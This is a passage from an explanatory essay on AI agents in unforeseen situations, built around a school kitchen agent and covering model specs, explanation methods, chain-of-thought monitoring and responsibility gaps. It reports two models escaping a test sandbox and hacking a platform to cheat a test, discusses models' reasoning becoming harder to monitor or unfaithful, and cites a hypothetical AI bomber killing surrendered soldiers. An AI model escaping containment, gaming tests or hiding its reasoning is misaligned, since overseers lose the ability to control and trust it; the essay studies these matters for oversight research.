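Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that addresses the kitchen agent's problem almost directly. According to the passage, a model that only follows the literal instructions will fail "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". If it instead decides for itself what a person truly wants, it replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they may regret it. This is sensible when the user is at the keyboard, but when the manager is asleep, the agent has nobody to consult and must decide for itself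 whether to act or wait.

Mowshowitz still regards the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case.

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct of 14 September 2026 is based on the idea that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

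On its own, that last requirement would make the kitchen agent leave the children without lunch if the approved website were the only permitted source. Anthropic's approach would give the agent more freedom to find the sandwiches, but also to reason its way into the contract. All three companies combine rules with judgement, and they differ mainly in which takes priority when the two conflict.

### Rules or judgement

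The main advantage of a rule is that people can check whether an agent followed it. According to Hürriyet Daily News, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a test of their cybersecurity skills. People don't need a theory of good judgement to see that the models crossed a line. A rule also makes it harder for an agent to reason its way to an exception.

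Rules work best when obeying them is always possible and seldom does much harm. A model can always decline to help with a biological weapon, and an occasional unnecessary refusal does little harm. Feeding a school is different because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

An agent that uses judgement can adapt to such cases, but its decisions are much harder to verify. To decide whether the agent judged well, the manager has to know what it knew, what it weighed and what else it could have done. She would depend on the agent's account of its reasoning, which may be wrong. Even if the agent has judged well about bread for a year, she can't tell from that whether it judges well about contracts.

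Anthropic also argues that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever somebody discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person in front of it. Anthropic fears that this lesson would then spread to other situations. The concern is plausible because training on narrow tasks has had wide effects before. For example, models that learned to write insecure code began to misbehave elsewhere. However, the argument doesn't include a measured comparison of rules and reasons.

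*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compares general with specific instructions. The researchers trained models on feedback from another model, which judged their answers by written principles. The paper reports that a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make the largest models harmless in conversation and to stop them from expressing a desire for power, which the principle doesn't mention. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. This is evidence that stating a general purpose can guide a model in cases the instructions don't list. But the models were far weaker than today's, and the researchers measured what they said in conversation, not how they acted when they could, for example, make payments.

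Other evidence suggests that judgement is likely to fail at noticing which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025), cited by Baum and colleagues, found that language models did well on clearly presented ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were mixed with irrelevant detail. The liquidator's website poses the same difficulty. An agent might reason well about allergies if asked, but never notice that the page doesn't list any allergens.

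Improving the document also doesn't immediately improve the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them.

Because of gaps like this, Baum and colleagues hold that an agenda must keep the reasons behind its rules, that people must be able to compare the agent's conduct with it, and that revisions must reliably change what the agent does. They say people should wait to use a high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight if current technology can't meet these conditions. That seems right for an agent that could cause serious and permanent harm, but a school might reasonably accept an imperfect agenda for one that buys bread, with a low spending limit and a full freezer as backup.

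## Explaining a decision made in a new situation

The kitchen agent ordered the sesame rolls that made a pupil ill, and its log records the reason as "closest match to usual product". The manager wants to know whether that is true, the software firm wants to know what to change, and the pupil's parents want to know why nothing in the process checked for sesame.

### What counts as an explanation

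People who write about AI often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" interchangeably, and no definitions are generally accepted. The terms are easier to tell apart when all three are applied to the same example, such as an order of rolls.

| Term | Meaning | For the sesame rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can inspect the system's parts and records | The software firm can open the model, the log and a saved copy of the web page |
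| Interpretability | People can work out how the system's inner workings turn inputs into decisions | An engineer traces the computation that ranked these rolls above the others |
| Understandability | A particular person can follow the account they get | The manager can follow a sentence about the page but not a diagram of the network |
| Explanation | An account of why the system made this decision and not another | The agent chose the rolls because the page listed them first |
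| Justification | Reasons why the decision was a good one | The rolls were cheap and could arrive by morning |

A system can have one of these without the next. For example, an open language model is transparent in one sense because anyone can download its parameters, but there are billions of them, too many for a person to read.

People most often confuse explanation with justification. "Closest match to usual product" would be a decent reason for the purchase, but it may have played no part in the choice. The true explanation may be "The page listed them first", which is a poor reason to buy food for children. A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the decision, even if they reflect badly on the system. One way to check is to ask whether the agent would have chosen differently in other circumstances. If it would have bought plain rolls had the page listed those first,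 the log is misleading.

On an ordinary night this hardly matters, because the manager knows what a good order looks like and can judge it directly. When the seller is unknown, she has less to compare the order with, so she relies more on the agent's explanation of its choice.

### Who needs it, and how soon

Suppose the manager is awake at two in the morning and has half a minute to approve the order. An explanation can supply only one of the four things an effective overseer needs, knowledge of the situation, and she has time for very little of it. It would be enough to tell her that the seller is new and that its page lists no allergens. Knowing why the agent preferred these rolls to the ones below them would not help her yet.

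An investigator has weeks to examine the decision and needs much more information, including what the agent failed to consider. But some of the evidence may be gone by Monday if the new wholesaler has rewritten its page or the liquidator's site has gone offline. Running the agent again may not help either, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and the agent could order something else the second time. Someone therefore has to set up the software in advance to save the page, the model version and all the text the model received. This is inexpensive and doesn't require predicting what will go wrong.

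Neither account helps the parents much. They want to know which facts about their child the agent considered, and whether the school could have prevented the illness. The law gives people a right to an explanation in some cases, but the parents are asking for something closer to a justification, and there may not be one.

### LIME, SHAP and products that never existed

Attribution methods divide the credit for a decision among the input features. The two best known are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both work from outside the model, using software that alters the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes.

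Suppose the kitchen agent ranks products with a small scoring program that uses two features, whether the name matches the usual product and whether the page lists the product first. The old wholesaler always listed the usual rolls first, so the training data contained only products with both features, which were meant to score high, and products with neither. The sesame rolls happened to have both features and scored 90 out of 100. To explain that score, the software makes up three other products.

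| Name matches | Listed first | Score | Occurred in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 30 | No |
| No | Yes | 80 | No |
| No | No | 10 | Yes |

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much each feature adds to the score, and averages over the orders in which the features could be added:

name: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (90 − 80)] = 15

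position: ½ × [(80 − 10) + (90 − 30)] = 65

The two shares add up to 80, the difference between the highest score and the lowest. LIME instead fits a simple formula, score ≈ *a* + *b* × name + *c* × position, and gives more weight to the products most like the original. If each change halves a product's weight, *b* is about 13 and *c* is about 63. Both methods suggest that position mattered far more than the name, which contradicts the log.

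However, the program never encountered half of the products in the table. Training fixed only the scores of 90 and 10, so a second program trained on the same year of orders might have swapped the 30 and the 80. SHAP would then attribute 65 points to the name and 15 to the position, even though both programs would have placed the same order every night for a year and both would have bought the sesame rolls.

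Testing a program on inputs unlike its training data can be useful. Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, and only then found out that the agent was heading for the end of the level. Similarly, the firm learns from the invented products what its program would do if a page listed the usual rolls third, which may well happen. The results are less useful when the altered inputs could never occur. With twenty features, random changes soon produce impossible products, such as a frozen roll sold by the litre, and a program's response to those is poor evidence of how it would respond to a real page. In a new situation, the original input may itself be unlike anything in training, in which case every altered version is too.

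Attribution also can't identify a factor the program did not take into account, such as the one that made the pupil ill. The program has no feature for sesame or for a missing allergen list, so neither will appear in the explanation, however carefully someone computes it.

Both methods suit small scoring programs better than language models, because a language model's features would be thousands of words, and deleting some of them leaves broken sentences.

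### Rules that people can read

Another approach is to build the system to keep a readable record of how it makes decisions. In the 1970s, a medical program called MYCIN could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis of a blood infection. Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, argue for reviving this approach on a larger scale. In a cognitive architecture, separate subsystems handle goals, planning, deliberation and action, so people can ask which one produced a choice and what it would have done in other circumstances. Bickley and Torgler think this division also makes it easier to assign credit and blame.

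If the kitchen agent worked like Soar, its trace for the Sunday night might be:

1. The usual seller is unavailable, so look for another wholesaler.
2. This wholesaler delivers before seven, so consider its products.
3. This product's name matches the usual one, so propose it.
4. No other proposal is cheaper, so order it.

This explanation is faithful by construction because these rules produced the order. An investigator can also see at once that none of them concerns allergens, which neither SHAP nor the log entry would have shown.

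But a faithful trace can still mislead its reader. When the thermostat's thermometer sticks at 71 degrees, its trace is "between 70 and 72, so do nothing". This accurately reports how the program decided, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the freezing house is warm. Similarly, a rule that recognises an approved seller by its web address will match the liquidator's page. The trace will show that the rule matched, but not that the rule no longer fits.

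The trace also leaves out the reason for the rule. Perhaps the school approved the old wholesaler because it checked every label for allergens. The agent needed that reason on the Sunday night, but a list of approved addresses doesn't contain it. In hybrid systems, such as the agent that made pogo sticks, the readable part may also begin only after a neural network that nobody can read has supplied the label, such as "white rolls", that the rules operate on.

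Bickley and Torgler themselves expect future AI to face dilemmas that its creators did not foresee and could not have hard-coded solutions for. This weakens the case for hand-written rules, though cognitive architectures can also learn new ones. Their most useful feature in a new situation may be the impasse, Soar's signal that its knowledge is insufficient to choose. "No rule applies to this seller" is a short, true explanation that a manager could act on in half a minute. Unfortunately, the liquidator's page would not cause an impasse if the old rule still matched.

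### A model's written reasoning

Decisions made by agents built on language models seem easier to explain, since many of these agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. An investigator could rely on it if it always faithfully described how the agent reached its decision.

A model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers by a different method. It gave that explanation afterwards, but reasoning written before an answer can also leave out what mattered. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a question, then the same question with a clue that points to a certain answer. If the clue changes the answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful. The software firm could run a similar test by shuffling the order of products on the wholesaler's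 page. If the agent then bought whatever came first and still wrote "closest match to usual product", the firm would know that the stated reason was at best incomplete. Passing is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning might mention the clue but omit another influence that nobody thought to test.

Reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful for oversight. Even if it is sloppy about the details, it may reveal that an agent is about to do something it shouldn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The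 reader is usually another AI model, which can keep up with the agent when no person could. In the kitchen, a second model might notice that the agent's reasoning never mentions allergens, and alert the manager. But it would have to know that allergens should come up, and the next surprise may involve something that neither model considers.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. The newest evidence suggests their concern was justified. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures.

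The first is how well a model does without writing any reasoning. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve this way, it has to work through the steps in text, and that text helps produce the answer. Once the model can solve the problem without writing the steps, any steps it does write may play no part in producing the answer. OpenAI found that the ability to solve problems without written reasoning grows as base models achieve lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The first stage of training is more or less meant to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link and wants every leading developer to publish its own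 figures. Some changes to the network's design have a similar effect to lowering perplexity.

The second measure is how far a model can control the content of its reasoning when asked. If it can, the text is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Earlier tests by OpenAI were reassuring, since models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more training after the first stage. The later study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. OpenAI accepts that both measures are imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

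Tests of actual models also suggest that monitoring is getting harder. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes OpenAI's own safety documentation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that monitoring depends on while testing leading models before release, and found that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that oversight includes investigating incidents as well as tracking agents in use, so the decline matters to investigators too.

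None of this makes the decline inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning *R* is informative about its answer *A*. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer:

*I*(*R*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *R*)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If the agent is equally likely to order any of four products, a reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Reasoning that settles which one it will order removes both bits, while reasoning that would fit all four removes none. The training improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

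This result is encouraging, but informative reasoning can still be unfaithful. If an agent writes, "These are the closest match, so I will order the sesame rolls," its reasoning predicts the order perfectly, even if it chose the rolls for their position on the page. That reasoning is enough for a monitor that has to stop a bad order, but it could mislead an investigator who wants to prevent the next one.

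### Decisions that rest on concepts people lack

Sometimes a faithful explanation exists but people can't follow it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Spectators could not have told at the time, just by looking at the move, whether it was brilliant or a blunder. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

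Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether people can learn what such a program knows. They used AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. They looked for concepts in the internal numbers its network computes for each position, and treated each concept as a direction in that space of numbers. The search went roughly as follows:

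1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. For each, find the simplest direction in the network's numbers that accounts for the plan AlphaZero chose.
3. Keep the concepts that help another AI system, which doesn't know them, to choose AlphaZero's moves.
4. Keep those that patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe better than patterns from human games do.

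The researchers taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, through chess puzzles instead of verbal descriptions. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player had.

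| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a pawn could chase it back to that same square. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the opposing king's shelter. In one variation, that weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. Their score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

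The lesson did not convey another concept, about using space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson missed it in a later puzzle. Some players also mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they fell back on older habits.

Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. However, Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people cannot learn a machine's concepts.

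It is much less useful to somebody who has to approve a decision. The pupils were among the best players alive, had time to study, and already knew that AlphaZero was stronger than they were. A manager who gets a strange order at two in the morning has none of these advantages. If the agent's reason involves a pattern in supplier behaviour that nobody in catering has noticed, she can't learn the pattern before the order closes or assume that the reason is sound.

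### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a simple, faithful explanation may not improve decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this on familiar and unfamiliar cases in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI for both tasks had trained only on defendants above their mid-twenties, so younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. In a third task, people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, and the unfamiliar cases were very short biographies.

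Each task had 1,296 participants, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Without any help, people compared with the AI as follows (percentage correct):

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

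Other groups got explanations, some only during practice and some throughout. One kind used colour to mark the details that counted for or against the AI's prediction. An interactive kind also let people change a detail, such as the defendant's age, and see whether the prediction changed. The AI was a simple weighted sum, so these explanations could show its actual weights.

Every group did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, at least partly because the AI did worse on them. Some groups did slightly better than the AI on unfamiliar cases in the two crime tasks, but never by a statistically significant margin. As one would hope, people followed wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases in the crime tasks, but this did not happen in the profession task.

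The interactive explanations made people in the crime tasks more likely to find the AI's help useful, but did not make them more accurate. People who had the explanations were more likely to focus on age and race as the important factors, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Pilot interviews suggest one reason. The AI had learned that a charge of violence made a defendant less likely to break the terms of release, but one participant thought it should make a defendant more likely to do so. Although the explanation was faithful, it only convinced the participant that the AI was wrong.

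The experiment used online workers rather than judges, and a 22-year-old defendant barely counts as an unforeseen environment. Everyone who saw the AI's predictions also saw at least the coloured details, so Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction alone. They do show that people can have an accurate account of how a system works, and even experiment with it, and still not notice when a case is unlike those it was trained on.

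A plain warning that a case is unfamiliar might help more. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park et al., 2021) converted a measure of how much a medical case differed from the training data into a score that people could read. Participants trusted results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. The score showed only whether a case resembled the training data, not why the system had reached its conclusion. It would not have caught the sesame if the baker had changed the recipe without updating the page, because the page would still have looked familiar.

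### Is reliability enough?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers can use a weapon responsibly without being able to explain its choices, as long as they know when it works and when it doesn't. He gives the example of anti-tank weapons that find their targets by sound and vibration, without AI. He extends the point to more complex systems and compares them to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict them without being able to fully explain their behaviour. He also fears that an "explainable" label could become a formality, and that people would then take less trouble to learn a system's limits.

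Much of this is right, since nobody would choose an agent that explained its mistakes well over one that made far fewer. But the argument depends on people knowing when the system will work, and in an unforeseen environment they no longer know. A dog handler is confident because the dog has been in similar situations before. *To Err Is AI!* notes that accuracy measured on one set of data becomes an unreliable guide when the data change. The kitchen agent's perfect record, for example, came from buying from a wholesaler that no longer existed.

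Wood thinks explanation matters most to the engineers who design a system and to those who investigate when it does something new and unwanted. Unforeseen environments are likely to produce such behaviour, so by his argument explanation is more valuable there, though more for the investigator than for the user.

The manager at two in the morning would probably gain most from a reliable agent and a blunt warning that the seller is new. On Monday, the software firm has to decide whether to give the scoring program a field for allergens, stop it from using the order of the page, or replace the language model. Knowing how often the agent has been right won't help the firm choose.

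## Moral responsibility for a decision nobody foresaw

The parents of the pupil who ate the sesame rolls may get a full explanation of the order and still want to know whose fault it was. Nobody told the agent to buy sesame. The manager was asleep, the software firm had never heard of the new wholesaler, and the agent is a program. It seems that someone should answer for a harm like this, but perhaps nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

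### Matthias's argument

The term dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, discussed machines that go on learning while people use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose differently.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict or control everything it does.
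3. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.

With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who has control. If someone burns down their house with a candle that works normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine can do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer built a toy that improves its own walk, and the parents switched it on, but nobody chose the gallop. He adds that a machine can't learn by trial and error without making errors, so the manufacturer can't remove them all beforehand.

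The model inside the kitchen agent probably stopped learning before the school bought it. The argument still applies because it requires only an action that nobody could predict, and a model that has stopped learning can still take such an action in a new situation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) likewise hold in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that systems that don't learn can create responsibility gaps.

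### Programmer, officer or machine

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

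The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more the weapon learns from its own experience, the less the programmers are responsible for its choices, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The officer who sent the aircraft seems easier to hold responsible, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

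The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. The army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that could move people to pity. A machine that suffered like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

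Someone who thinks punishment exists to change behaviour could hold an agent responsible even if it cannot suffer, since developers can retrain it. If being responsible means giving one's reasons, a language model already produces text that looks like reasons. But these may not be the reasons that produced the decision, and people have to do the retraining, so for now blaming the agent would mostly excuse the people around it.

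Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Matthias accepts much the same gap in responsibility but thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it has to deal with the gap another way.

Sparrow also compares the weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. The comparison weakens his argument in one respect, since most people would blame the commander who armed the child, and blame the commander more because the child can't answer for the killing. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for arming the child but not for that particular death. Much of the later debate is about whether this distinction matters.

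### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. The last column applies their definitions to the school kitchen.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | A gap in the school kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Everyone who had a part in the order has a good excuse |
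| Moral accountability | A duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people | The manager can't tell the parents why the agent chose those rolls |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its actions to a public forum | The council can't answer questions because the software firm keeps its methods secret |
| Active responsibility | A duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm | The engineers think allergies are the caterer's job, and the caterer thinks the software handles them |

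These gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. A better explanation of the agent's choice would help the manager face the parents, but it wouldn't make the engineers think about allergies. Some of the causes are older than AI. In any large organisation, many people can each contribute a little to a harm without anyone being clearly to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

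Active responsibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because only it, of the four, concerns what people do before the harm. If either the engineers or the caterer had thought allergies were their job, the pupil might not have fallen ill.

### What deployers can foresee

One objection to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't require such detailed knowledge. The software firm did not foresee the bankruptcy, but it surely knew that something unforeseen would eventually happen. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame for a resulting injury even if they didn't know which child would pick it up.

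Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then kills civilians, and to a car company manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. Such people "could and should have known better". Matthias had tried to rule out this argument. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, a given lift may still go wrong, so the figure can't help us decide who is responsible. This reply is weak, because an artillery officer knows only how widely shells scatter, not where a particular shell will land, and that knowledge is enough to make the officer responsible for firing near a village.

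The objection is weaker in an unforeseen environment, where nobody knows the scatter. The firm's figures for the kitchen agent all come from nights when the old wholesaler was trading. The firm knows they may not hold on other nights, so it has good reason to limit how much the agent can spend and how long it can commit the school for. If the firm set no limits, it is to blame, even though it couldn't have guessed what would go wrong. But if it took every sensible precaution, it is not to blame merely for knowing that some risk remained, since by that standard everyone who drives a car would be to blame too.

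### Control through command

Other critics reject the claim about control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and can be responsible because they are in command, even if they don't choose each action. Sven Nyholm similarly regards a person and an automated system as collaborators, and holds the people who supervise the system and can change it responsible. An organisation can be in command too. The caterer chose the agent, set its limits and could have switched it off at any time in the past year.

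Sparrow would answer that influence is not enough to make an officer responsible, and that blaming the officer for a machine's own choices may be unjust. He is right that command gives people only partial control over a machine, but that is also true of command over human subordinates, and people still hold superiors responsible for what their subordinates do.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that people rely on shared understanding when they delegate to each other, and Baum and colleagues point out that this understanding is unreliable with an AI agent. Commanding an agent therefore gives less control than commanding a person, and probably gives the least in situations that the instructions don't cover.

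### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but asks when they occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted its exact behaviour, but she is obviously to blame for not taking care. The same goes for anyone who is reckless or means harm. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care, and Königs challenges believers in gaps to describe such a case. Others, including Daniel Tigard, deny that gaps exist.

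An AI agent can make a mistake that is nobody's fault, even though the same mistake would be someone's fault if a person made it. Suppose a cook needs rolls without sesame, reads a web page that plainly lists it, and orders them anyway. The cook has been careless. If a manager instead gives the job to a thoroughly tested agent and it makes the same mistake, neither she nor the people who built and tested the agent have been careless.

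Himmelreich defines a gap in a similar way, by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on the imagined person's circumstances, which the definition leaves open. Those circumstances are easy to specify in the kitchen case, where the cook has the same page, the same time and the same list of allergies. Gaps of this kind seem to be real, though much rarer than Matthias suggested.

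Königs also doubts that gaps do much harm, for example by encouraging bad behaviour. If carelessness is still blameworthy, people can escape blame only by being careful. But it is hard to say how careful they must be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that if this were left to engineers, they would be deciding when they themselves are blameless. This reply is especially strong for unforeseen environments, because there is no record of what careful people do in them.

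In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne thinks it makes no sense to say that responsibility gaps exist but needn't trouble anyone, which he compares to a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection seems to be mainly about wording, and Königs could choose another name for the gaps.

John Danaher has suggested that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When two patients need the last bed in intensive care, any choice wrongs one of them, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor the guilt. This argument has some merit, but the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would still want to know why, and a person would still have decided to leave the choice to a machine. Ordering bread for a school kitchen isn't a tragic choice, so a responsibility gap there wouldn't spare anyone that kind of guilt.

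### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person blamed similarly protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. The Uber operator in Tempe was the only person prosecutors charged, but she is only a partial example because she was also at fault for watching a video.

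A responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, may lead to a moral crumple zone, where someone gets more blame than they deserve. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that when people can't find anyone who deserves blame, they may look for a scapegoat. In the kitchen, the scapegoat would probably be the manager. Her "cancel" button didn't work with the liquidator, but the log would still show that she hadn't pressed it.

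In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and his colleagues, participants read about crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The crashes were imaginary, and people may judge an AI agent doing office work differently from a car.

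Operators may feel less responsible than others think they are. Like the participants in the drone experiment who had no meaningful choice, a manager with a useless button could easily feel that she had little to do with an illness for which everyone else blames her.

### Tracing

One way to avoid both unfair blame and no blame at all is to decide who will be responsible before anything goes wrong. This is the purpose of tracing, one of the two conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that, for each relevant action of a system, it must be possible to identify at least one person involved in its design or use who

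- knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, and
- understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

The same person has to meet both conditions. In the kitchen, an engineer may know that nobody has tested the agent with unfamiliar sellers, but not that anyone would hold him responsible for a school lunch. The manager knows that she is responsible for lunch, but the salesman told her that the software "handles allergies". Tracing fails here because each of them meets only one condition. The firm could easily fix this by telling the manager what it hasn't tested.

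Nobody can know all of an agent's limits in situations that nobody has imagined, but people can know some of them. Knowing that the agent had been tested with only one wholesaler would have been enough to make a sensible manager cautious on the night of the bankruptcy.

### A duty to answer without fault

Tracing still leaves the case in which the right person knew enough and took every reasonable precaution. In 2024 Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argued that such a person can be responsible without being to blame. He uses a famous example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener says that people are morally answerable for a harm if they

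- caused it or contributed to it, and
- had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets both conditions, so he owes the child's parents an answer. He has to explain what he did and what care he took, acknowledge his part in the death, and perhaps apologise. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The driver still has to answer to the parents even if he shows that he was careful and so avoids blame.

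Kiener's argument for this duty starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father promises to take his children to the beach and can't, his reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologizing. The driver had reasons to protect the child, and now that he has failed, the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Telling them that the accident had nothing to do with him would insult them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

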